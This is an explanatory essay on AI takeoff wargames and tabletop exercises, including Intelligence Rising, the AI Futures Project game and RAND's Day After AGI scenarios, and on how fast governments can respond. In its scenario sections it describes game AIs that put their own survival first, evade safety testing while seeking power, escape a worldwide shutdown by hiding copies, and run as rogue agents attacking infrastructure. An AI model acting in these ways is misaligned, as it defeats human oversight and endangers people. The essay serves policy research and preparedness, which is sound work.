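# Tabletop exercises and wargames of AI takeoff, and what they reveal about response speed

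## What these exercises are and how one could speed up a response

A tabletop exercise or wargame of AI takeoff is a simulation in which people play governments, companies and other organisations during a period of very fast AI progress or a crisis caused by AI. Armies and emergency planners have long used the same methods for invasions, floods, bombings and epidemics. The AI versions are newer but no longer rare. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers and industry leaders for the disruption that advanced AI may bring. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system able to do any intellectual task a person can; definitions are disputed.) *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of one game, Intelligence Rising. For response speed,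 being prepared means that a government or AI developer acts sooner in a real crisis than it would have without the exercise, which is much harder to achieve than running an engaging session.

### Tabletops, functional exercises and wargames

In a tabletop exercise, people sit together and say what they would do in response to a scenario, without moving real staff or equipment. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes a basic form, where the scenario stays fixed and a facilitator puts problems to the group, from a more advanced one, where scripted messages change the scenario during play. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop held in Manchester, England, on 22 March 2017. Its 108 participants, mostly health service commanders, talked through how the region would treat around 400 casualties from two simultaneous incidents, using a new plan for spreading patients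 across hospitals.

In a functional exercise, real organisations respond to a simulated event using their actual command centres, plans and communication channels. It runs in real time, although the movement of people and vehicles is usually simulated. A week after Elsa, staff in Manchester held Exercise Socrates, which simulated a bombing and gun attack at the city's airport. They distributed 187 imaginary casualties, and hospitals received the patients' details as the exercise ran. Socrates was strictly a hybrid, part command-post exercise and part treatment drill. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) studied both exercises because a real bombing struck the city two months later.

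A wargame has opposing players whose decisions change what happens next. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) makes this feedback central to its definition and gives an early example. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany had won by the time the army could organise.

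People use these labels loosely. FEMA classes games as discussion-based exercises, alongside tabletops. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, but it would be a wargame under the Ministry's definition because it has competing teams, playing states and AI developers, whose decisions shape the story.

### Why response time matters in an AI takeoff

AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the older term "intelligence explosion" for much the same thing, in which years of progress happen in months or less. In the version they consider most pressing, AI systems take over a growing share of research and produce better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster.

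Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and if it is below 1, progress fades. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with wide uncertainty. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. Many things could slow it, including training runs that last three months or more and a shortage of computing power for experiments.

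Some writers imagine an even faster takeoff. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues against such speed where a takeoff would need new physical experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter. The disagreement matters for exercises because no cabinet responds within minutes, so only measures already in force would help against a takeoff that fast. Over weeks or months a response is at least conceivable, and its speed may determine whether it helps.

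*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, examines three dangers: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), and users getting round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. They recommend emergency plans and war games as part of that preparation.

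### Five steps and a deadline

Response time runs from the first available sign of a crisis to the moment an effective measure is in force. It has five parts. Suppose that an AI developer's internal systems begin to improve much faster than anyone forecast:

- **Detecting**: someone notices the jump and reports it.
- **Diagnosing**: specialists establish that it is real and what is causing it.
- **Deciding**: leaders choose a measure, say a pause on certain work in certain data centres.
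- **Obtaining authority and money**: lawyers find or create the power to order the pause, and a treasury pays for enforcing it.
- **Carrying out**: officials reach the operators, the work stops, and inspectors confirm that it has stopped.

The warning window is the time between the first usable sign of the danger and the point after which acting no longer helps. A response is in time only if its five parts together take no longer than this window. The numbers below are invented, and the window is 60 days from that first sign.

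| Days (invented) | Starting point | Decision time halved | Authority granted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Diagnosing | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Deciding | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Obtaining authority and money | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Carrying out | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| **Total** | **82** | **77** | **54** |
| Against a window of 60 | 22 late | 17 late | 6 to spare |

Halving the decision step still leaves the response 17 days late. Even an instant decision would leave a total of 72 days, which is still too late. Granting authority in advance cuts 30 days to 2 and brings the response inside the window without anyone thinking faster. This is a problem for exercises, because the senior people in them naturally spend the day making decisions.

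The answer depends on the numbers used. Neither improvement is needed if the window is 90 days, and neither is enough if it is 50. Adding up the steps also assumes that they happen one after another. If officials look for money while specialists are still diagnosing, the total falls even though no step gets shorter. But any given delay matters more during takeoff. At ten times today's pace, 82 days would bring as much progress as about two and a quarter years do now.

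Public health has real measurements of this kind. The "7-1-7" target gives health authorities seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible body and seven days to complete a set of early response actions. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events, nearly all outbreaks, in five countries. The median times were 6 days for detection, 0 for notification and 8 for early response, and only 11 events met all three targets. Responders typically finished the first of the seven early actions on the day of notification and the last more than a week later, so a quick first action is a poor guide to when a response will be complete. The most common obstacle to detection was health workers not suspecting the disease, and the most common obstacle to response was obtaining resources.

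The countries picked these events themselves, so the medians may not be typical. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, used the same measure on 1,435 events in Thailand, and half of them met all three targets. The 7-1-7 stages are also coarser than the five parts above, since laboratory confirmation (diagnosis) and infection control (carrying out) both fall into the last seven days. But dated records of many real events show which step is slow, and there are too few AI emergencies to compile equivalent records.

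The advance-authority column also has a real counterpart. Early in 2020, several UN agencies and the Red Crescent agreed on a common trigger for acting before floods in Bangladesh. Conditions met the trigger that July, leaving ten days to act. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipating the Bangladesh floods in 2020* (2021) reports that a central UN fund released 2.8 million dollars within four hours, which the United Nations called the fastest allocation in the fund's history. Staff had completed every approval beforehand, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, and help reached about 220,000 people within five days. The UN World Food Programme's *Acting Before a Flood to Protect the Most Vulnerable* (2021) reports that the agency responded 100 days faster than it had to floods in 2019, but that figure compares two different floods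 and comes from an organisation describing its own work. Floods are also an easier case because they recur, forecasters can see them coming, and cash is a known remedy. A trigger for an AI takeoff would have to describe an event that nobody has yet seen.

### How an exercise could save days

An exercise can begin to help in two ways on the day it is played. Practice can make participants quicker to recognise a situation, decide what to do and do it. Meeting their counterparts can help them find the right person sooner when they need someone to act on a warning or approve a request.

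Some of the best evidence that practice helps comes from Manchester, but it is limited. After a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the attack, and interviewed 21. Those who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their own training higher than the others did. Of the participants in the Socrates exercise, 86 per cent said it had made a difference to how they responded, against 38 per cent for the Elsa tabletop. But the survey found no significant difference in clarity of roles, communication, command or personal performance between people who had taken part in an exercise and people who had not. This may be because experienced staff helped the others, as Skryabina and colleagues suggest. They call their evidence strong and objective, but it consists of what responders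 remembered and felt, and it includes no timings that compare the two groups.

The benefits of practice also fade. One interviewee panicked for a couple of minutes, then found the card listing the actions for the role and "fell into training mode", but could not say whether this would have worked six months after the exercise. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*, which covers 81 outbreaks in Uganda, found that frequent past experience of similar outbreaks was among the strongest predictors of a faster response. This is consistent with practice helping, although the experience came from real outbreaks, not exercises.

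The evidence on contacts is again mostly testimony. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries that had exercised together said this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. The same review found that participants rated exercises lowest for identifying key gaps.

That low rating is a problem for the remaining routes, because each of them usually starts from a gap that somebody has spotted, and each needs somebody to act after the players go home:

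- An **agreed trigger** shortens the decision, since leaders have already settled what they will do when a stated condition holds. If the agreement covers legal powers and funds, as in Bangladesh, it shortens that step as well.
- A **written playbook** spares people from working out in mid-crisis who does what.
- **Capacity bought afterwards**, such as monitoring tools, trained staff, ships or a standing fund, can shorten detection or delivery. Bochner and colleagues point to a study from Nigeria in which a revolving fund for outbreak investigations led to faster responses.

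The routes can work together. Manchester's plan for distributing casualties fixed in advance how many patients each hospital would take, so ambulance controllers did not have to phone hospitals to ask on the night of the bombing. Planners had drafted it before the exercises and were still refining it. According to one interviewee, Socrates gave commanders enough confidence in the plan to use it. In the weeks between the exercise and the attack, blood transfusion staff also fixed small faults that Socrates had exposed.

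### From scenario to faster response

For these later routes, an exercise speeds up a real response only if playing the scenario produces a finding, the finding leads to a corrective action, and that action makes the response faster. FEMA's doctrine for exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), covers the middle steps in detail. Evaluators write an after-action report on strengths and weaknesses. Participants then agree on corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline, and someone tracks them until completion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that government policy in their games tended to be slow and reactive. By FEMA's standard, this is only a finding, because it assigns nobody a task. Even a proper corrective action may save no time. The doctrine's model example is a seminar to clear up confusion about who handles chemical spills, with a date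 for finishing the planning of the seminar.

An exercise can reveal a problem that then goes unfixed. In May 2016, a year before the Arena bombing, the police in Manchester took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, which included a mock terrorist attack on a shopping centre. The force duty officer, the inspector who runs the first stage of such a response, was overwhelmed. This happened again on the night of the real attack. Within 26 minutes the officer on duty was struggling to fill all the roles at once and colleagues could hardly get through by telephone, according to *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, Police Professional's report from the public inquiry. The city's health service had used its exercises, but Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier ones that could have lightened the officer's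 load.

The Ministry of Defence presents Grierson's game as an example of a wargame whose findings changed plans and then improved the response to a real war. One of the game's architects made sure that its results reached Parliament, the army reworked its mobilisation and Channel-crossing plans, and in 1914 the British force was in the right place at the right time. The Ministry gives the game much of the credit, but nine years of other preparations also came between the game and the war. The handbook also lists the Entente Cordiale with France among the results, although Britain and France signed it in April 1904, the year before Grierson played. There is firmer evidence that the game revealed a measured gap of 27 days in a shipping plan and that officials then changed the plan.

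AI games have produced many scenarios, play sessions and findings, but no real emergency on the scale they simulate has yet tested whether those findings speed up a response. Pandemic planners got such a test when COVID-19 arrived within months of Crimson Contagion, a large US influenza exercise held in 2019.

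## Games that play out the race to advanced AI

No emergency has yet tested the AI games' findings about response speed, so the only way to judge them is to look at how each game produces its results. Two long games have enough of a public record for this. Intelligence Rising covers the years leading up to very advanced AI, and an exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, covers the last few months. Governments often act too late in both games, partly because of how the designers set them up.

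### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried an AI strategy role-play in 2017, and by the autumn of 2019 they had turned it into a structured game. It normally has four teams. Two play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Most sessions have 8 to 12 players. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reports that a full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, who co-created the game, told Axios the creators had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and "it just doesn't work".

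US elections fall every second turn and represent the four-year presidential cycle, so a turn stands for about two years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the sequence:

1. Teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. An action can be almost anything, from offering visas to AI researchers to launching a cyberattack.
3. Each team divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances in AI depend on which others.
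4. All teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep policy actions or research secret from the other teams even after the turn ends.
5. The facilitator works out all the results at once, taking account of each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power, and often rolling dice.

The tree has four levels. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. As teams move up the tree, new AI products create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. Unaddressed concerns lower global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. A team that reaches the top level chooses whether to deploy its system, and a dice roll then determines whether the system is safe.

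### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. It is based on the memories of the three facilitators who ran them. Facilitators were encouraged to fill in a form after each game describing the main events, but they did so for only 17. A fourth researcher, who had run none of the games, gave each facilitator their own forms as a reminder. The three then listed their lessons separately and worked together to sort them into groups. When they write that something happened "in most games", they are giving their impression as experienced observers, not a count.

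According to the study, companies' progress outran governments' ability to plan for it in most games. Government teams mainly reacted to products companies had already released, and some players were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies pursued mass automation of jobs or radically transformative AI. As an illustration, the study describes the global stability score falling from 7 to 2 or 3 by turn four, about eight years into the story. Hostile moves between the United States and China contributed to such falls, so slow policy was not the only cause. Sometimes a government team acted firmly on AI safety in the first turns and then moved on to other goals.

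Earlier delays left players short of time at the end. When they portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the race often led to last-minute negotiations, which usually failed to produce terms both states could accept. Hurried agreements often collapsed in the closing minutes. In the few games with a deal to slow AI down or develop it jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat.

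No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators directly offered them that option in almost every game. Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had built AGI, and those games often ended better because the players had time to check that their systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

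### How much of this comes from the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments regulate or plan early. The game therefore cannot serve as evidence for that assumption. The three facilitators also helped design the game and co-wrote the study, so the same people set the assumption, ruled on the results and drew the lessons. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* makes a broader objection, that the designers expect extremely powerful and probably dangerous AI within a few years and that this view is "baked into the game's rules".

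The limit of two policy actions per turn, which the designers chose to make attention scarce, adds to this effect. By the end of turn four, a government team has taken eight policy actions in about eight years, or one a year. Companies have the same limit, but their research advances through the separate allocation, which uses no policy actions. A government team has to regulate, negotiate and defend itself with its two actions, and US teams sometimes spent both on winning the next election.

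Facilitators also make some measures harder to carry out. If the US government tries to nationalise an AI company, for example, they require extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. This is a reasonable guess about how hard it would be to obtain the authority, but because the guess is built into the rules, its effects can be mistaken for findings. The designers also made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts, partly so that players would expect quicker progress after the game. Real progress has since turned out to be closer to the game's pace than they had expected.

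The rules favor governments by letting an ordinary policy take effect when the facilitator resolves the turn, with no separate stage for drafting a law, finding money or hiring inspectors. Because a turn covers two years, a response that would take three months looks the same as one that would take eighteen, so the game cannot show how many weeks or months a government needs to respond.

If a game does not limit actions, how much a government can do depends on the game master's judgement during play, which is harder to inspect than a printed rule. *The Endgame*, a game for about 40 players that had a trial run in Berkeley, California, set no limit on what a team could do in a turn. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a game designer who played it, reports that players could not tell what the game master would allow, and that a team could just declare that it was releasing a new model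 or launching a cyberattack.

The objection does not apply to choices that the rules left open, and these support a narrower finding. Government teams were free to act early, but they used their limited actions mostly to pursue national advantage and to address problems that were already visible. Ignorance of the dangers is a poor explanation, because at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

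Teams could act quickly when they wanted to hold back a rival. In a run of the game that TIME watched in Paris, the US team decided to block all chip exports to China within about an hour of play. Later, with human-level systems in reach, no team put anything into safety research that turn. One team eventually deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped control and wiped out humanity. Governments acted every turn, but mostly on things other than safety, so "slow" may be the wrong word for much of what the facilitators saw.

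The refusal to delay deployment also remains useful as evidence, in part. The two-action limit does not explain it, since the facilitator offered the delay directly. But the game's victory conditions give teams a reason to press on, and a player who gambles with humanity's future risks only losing a game. The refusal is better evidence of how strongly a race can pressure people who know the risks than of what a real chief executive would do.

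It is also unclear whether officials would have played as these people did. The study's breakdown of groups includes AI companies, insurers, think tanks, training courses and students, but has no category for governments, although three games are listed under "other". Players on government teams often struggled to invent effective regulations. In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, based on research into governing advanced AI, but the study excludes the games that used it. If government teams act sooner with the tree, some of the slowness came from having nothing prepared, and a playbook could help. Comparing the two sets of games would be a fairly easy way to find out.

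Serving US officials have played out an AI race too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME about a planning process he began in 2022 to prepare for AGI. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played possible American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot compare the officials' choices with those of students and researchers.

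Gruetzemacher and colleagues make one practical suggestion about speed, which is that governments work out early how they might nationalise AI companies, with ample safeguards, so that leaders could use the option at very short notice. This would shorten the time needed to obtain authority, which was the bottleneck in the invented 82-day example. The case for it rests on how long real legislation and litigation take and does not depend on the game.

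### An exercise that starts near the end

Players in the AI Futures Project's exercise now start from a point inside *AI 2027*, a scenario the organisation published. *AI 2027* describes AI systems speeding up AI research until they far exceed human ability around the end of 2027. About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the scenario, so any agreement between the exercise and the scenario is weak support for either.

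According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the exercise takes 4 hours and works for 8 to 14 people, and the project has run it more than 30 times. The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers. China has stolen the system's weights and is running a copy, and research is speeding up on both sides.

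The project starts there because it considers this the last moment in its scenario that is close to a robust prediction. It thinks major government intervention is unlikely before then and expects governments to consider extreme moves afterwards. That may be right, but starting there means players can't take the early government action that often helped in Intelligence Rising.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one session. Other players took the roles of the US president, a chief of staff, and everyone working on AI safety. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, which came out as not evil but putting its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable at the pace set out in *AI 2027*. If a round is three months, each minute of discussion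 takes about three days of simulated time.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Players | usually 8–12 | 8–14 |
| Length | 4–5 hours | 4 hours |
| One round stands for | about 2 years | a few months |
| AI at the start | well short of AGI | a superhuman coder |
| Pace of AI progress | depends on teams' research choices | follows *AI 2027* by default |
| How the AI behaves | dice decide whether it is safe | a player acts for it, with values set by dice |

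Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In some, the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. Every run includes cyberattacks, and a few have escalated to a world war. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that the exercise is useful because every player pursues an assigned role's goals, which makes it harder to assume that a rival will passively accept a plan. But the players have only half an hour to spot their best moves, and someone has to rule quickly on whether those moves work. One person who had played both this exercise and *The Endgame* wanted to trust the simulations to respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that the game master's hurried rulings limited how well the games could do this.

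### Two attempts at a pause

One participant has described playing two variants of the exercise, which differed in who wanted to slow AI development. In the first, the US leadership was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the project expects. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership was the worried and competent one, and it regarded both human extinction and American dominance of AI as unacceptable. Companies, Europe and the safety community behaved roughly as the project expects, and the AIs won easily.

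Bargaining power accounts for much of the difference. The United States had more computing power and international influence. If talks failed, it could carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed a deal, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the risk. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not support the proposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington.

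The short timeline made this worse. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, which was too little time for China to close the gap in computing power. Each round covered three months, so players had three sets of moves, or ninety minutes at the table. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, thought that China could have played more boldly and pushed harder for a deal at the outset. Another run might support that view. The contrast is suggestive at best, because these were single sessions and chance helped determine the AI's goals.

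It is still useful, because in each run one government had made up its mind before play began. China decided almost immediately that it wanted a pause, but its speed didn't help, since a pause needed the consent of a government that did not want one. The short start date mattered most to the side with little leverage. Detection failed in the China run as well. The American companies tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided, and missed that it was seeking power.

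*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account, describes another run, held in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI went rogue in a way nobody could miss, and the players agreed to unplug the servers worldwide. Locking everything down took a few months, which was longer than the warning window. By then a very capable AI had got out and was hiding on a few scattered computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

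The few months that the shutdown took may reflect only the length of a round. In Adler's session, a single round stood for a few months. If the Washington game used the same clock, a shutdown ordered in one round and finished by the next would take a few months however efficiently the players organised it, so the delay would not show how fast real officials could find and switch off the world's data centres. The more durable lesson is that a shutdown can be completed and still fail if a copy of the AI escapes before it is finished. Whether one does depends on how quickly an AI can escape, which the exercise assumes rather than measures.

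In a variant for animal welfare campaigners, speed depended on the kind of action. In September 2025 the nonprofit Sentient Futures brought 19 leaders of the animal movement to Warsaw for a game with four rounds in three hours. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports that mass campaigns had no time to work. Sympathetic employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming and briefly succeeded, but lost their leverage once AGI could replace them. An agreement to pause AI also collapsed. But in the first round the US team banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, by executive order, and the effects lasted for the rest of the game. As in Paris, a government with the power to act alone moved quickly. The organisers, who describe themselves as amateurs, wrote the opening scenario and warn against reading the game as a prediction.

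### Making the warning window longer

The AI Futures Project has since turned from forecasting to advice. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out what it thinks governments should do. In this scenario, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Among other things, the project hopes the delay will give governments enough time to work out policy. Players in the exercises had a few months to act, whereas the plan tries to give governments years, so that even a slow response could arrive in time.

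The deal would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, gives some of the estimates behind the deal. About 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. The first verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and checks would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added under it, for example through kill switches controlled by the rival. These figures come from the proposers, and no two states have tried such an arrangement.

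An agreement to pause would also need preparation well before a crisis. AI Futures Project recounts that, while drafting a scenario, its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist, so they added earlier in the story a crash programme to develop it. The standard exercise cannot test that programme or a pause at that stage, because play begins after the superhuman coder has arrived.

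## Simulated cabinet meetings on AI crises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises cover a much shorter period than the two long games. A group of senior officials meets in the middle of a crisis, then meets again once the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. The players have to work out what has happened and advise the president, so they spend nearly all their time on the diagnosing and deciding stages of the response. The exercises mainly produce a list of what the players lacked for those tasks.

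### How a Day After exercise runs

Each exercise involves 10 to 16 people. In the standard version, they play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that discusses a crisis and recommends a course to the president. A facilitator chairs the meeting as the national security adviser. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

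In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of their objectives, the options their staffs have proposed and the likely results. The second turn repeats this with new facts. At the end, the players review their first response, and in some runs they also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented or softened it. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world with politics and weak points much like today's.

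Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. They look for the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted and the playbooks they wished existed. Players ask for some of these outright, and analysts infer others because notetakers also listen for needs that the conversation only implies.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises and incidents, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain for governments to legislate for them all beforehand. Governments can still make contingency plans, and RAND chose a short exercise because it can collect ideas for those plans from many kinds of people. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400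 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 players a run. RAND now puts the total number of runs in the hundreds. After-action reports on three of the scenarios cover 20 runs in total, and Girven said a later report would cover a fourth, Cyber Surprise.

These are tabletop exercises in the strict sense. No opposing team plays the attacker, and the designers write both turns in advance, so a good decision in the first turn can't prevent the events of the second, and a slow decision carries no penalty.

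### Waiting to know who did it

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. When the game starts, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. The government cannot tell who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls these agents, which have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

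In every run the players debated who was behind the attack, because the answer changed what they wanted to do. If it was China, they saw an act of war and favoured an assertive response to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's cooperation very quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close help in a global emergency, so the players couldn't save time by starting on every option at once.

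This finding comes partly from the design. The scenario hid the attacker's identity, and RAND included attribution among the questions it invited players to consider in the first turn, so we would expect players to find it important. We learn more from the clash between the options, since a real government with the same suspects would face it too. The designers also chose to have the answer arrive after a week, so the delay doesn't indicate how long real investigators would need.

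The players did identify some actions that they judged right whoever was to blame:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

These actions could save time because officials can begin them while specialists are still diagnosing the attack. Governments could strengthen cyberdefence and write plans for dealing with dangerous machines before any attack happens. Isolating data centres has to wait for the crisis, and it requires somebody to work out which ones are suspect.

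In all four runs, the players worried about further attacks. They said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards aggressive, preventive steps, even disruptive ones, so uncertainty did not always make them more cautious. A government in that position might act quickly against the wrong party.

### What the players could not do in time

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, but all four doubted that the US government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. When they tried to list what to unplug, they resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was far less detailed than they wanted. They also could not estimate how their emergency measures would affect the economy and daily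 life.

A more selective shutdown would need help from the companies that make, sell and operate the machines, some of them abroad. It might also need new hardware. Some players pointed out that a compromised machine might not respond to a remote command, so a shutdown switch would have to be physically built in. Two groups considered how to put such switches into many different products and raised concerns about security and civil rights. Resolving those concerns would take time, and if a government waited for the crisis to start, the agents would be spreading in the meantime.

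The players also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, to learn where the agents came from, whether their release was an accident or an attack, what they were trying to do and how to counter them. Many noted that most people who could do this analysis are in private companies. The government would also depend on the owners of affected networks for information about how the AI was behaving. Players were unsure whether the government should set up a team of its own or a standing partnership with AI developers.

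Once they knew that the attacker was a rogue AI, all four groups considered cooperation with China vital. They wanted a back channel for discussing rogue AI, set up beforehand so that both sides would already be familiar with it, and plans for rapid diplomacy more generally. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting American weakness during the crisis. These requests are in tension, which is another reason to set up the channel before a crisis.

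In the second turn, every group also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. All the groups wanted to attack the agents but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials might not be able to trust their own calls. Two groups wanted prepared messages for the public but disagreed about what to ask people to do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

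Many Robot Insurgency players thought that if the agents had spread as widely as the scenario described, an effective response might be nearly impossible. If they were right, the warning window had closed before the second meeting began, and a faster discussion there would have changed little. Their pessimism explains why the players put so much weight on resilience and on a detailed plan written before the crisis. The Washington run of the AI Futures Project's exercise ended in a similar position, and its designers had also chosen what the AI could do.

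Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled about two thirds of the seats, which matters when judging these lists. RAND also invited serving and former officials, including former deputy secretaries, from the intelligence community and from departments such as State, Treasury and Commerce.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
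| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **14** | **13** | **12** | **11** | **50** |

Everyone in the fourth run worked or had worked in government, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. Concerns about attribution, shutdown and China came up in both runs, so they do not seem specific to one profession. Trusted communications came up in only one run, so the point has much less support, although it seems sound. The designers also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, which makes exact comparison harder.

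### Disagreeing about how much time is left

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which nobody has attacked anyone. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

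The players first had to judge whether either claim was true. China's 12-month target implied something about what AI could soon do, and the company had an interest in being believed. Players wanted the government to understand the most advanced AI work at home and abroad well enough to check such claims. They also wanted it to judge quickly whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

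The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how each of them defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a decisive lead wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal processes. Others, who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind China, were more willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

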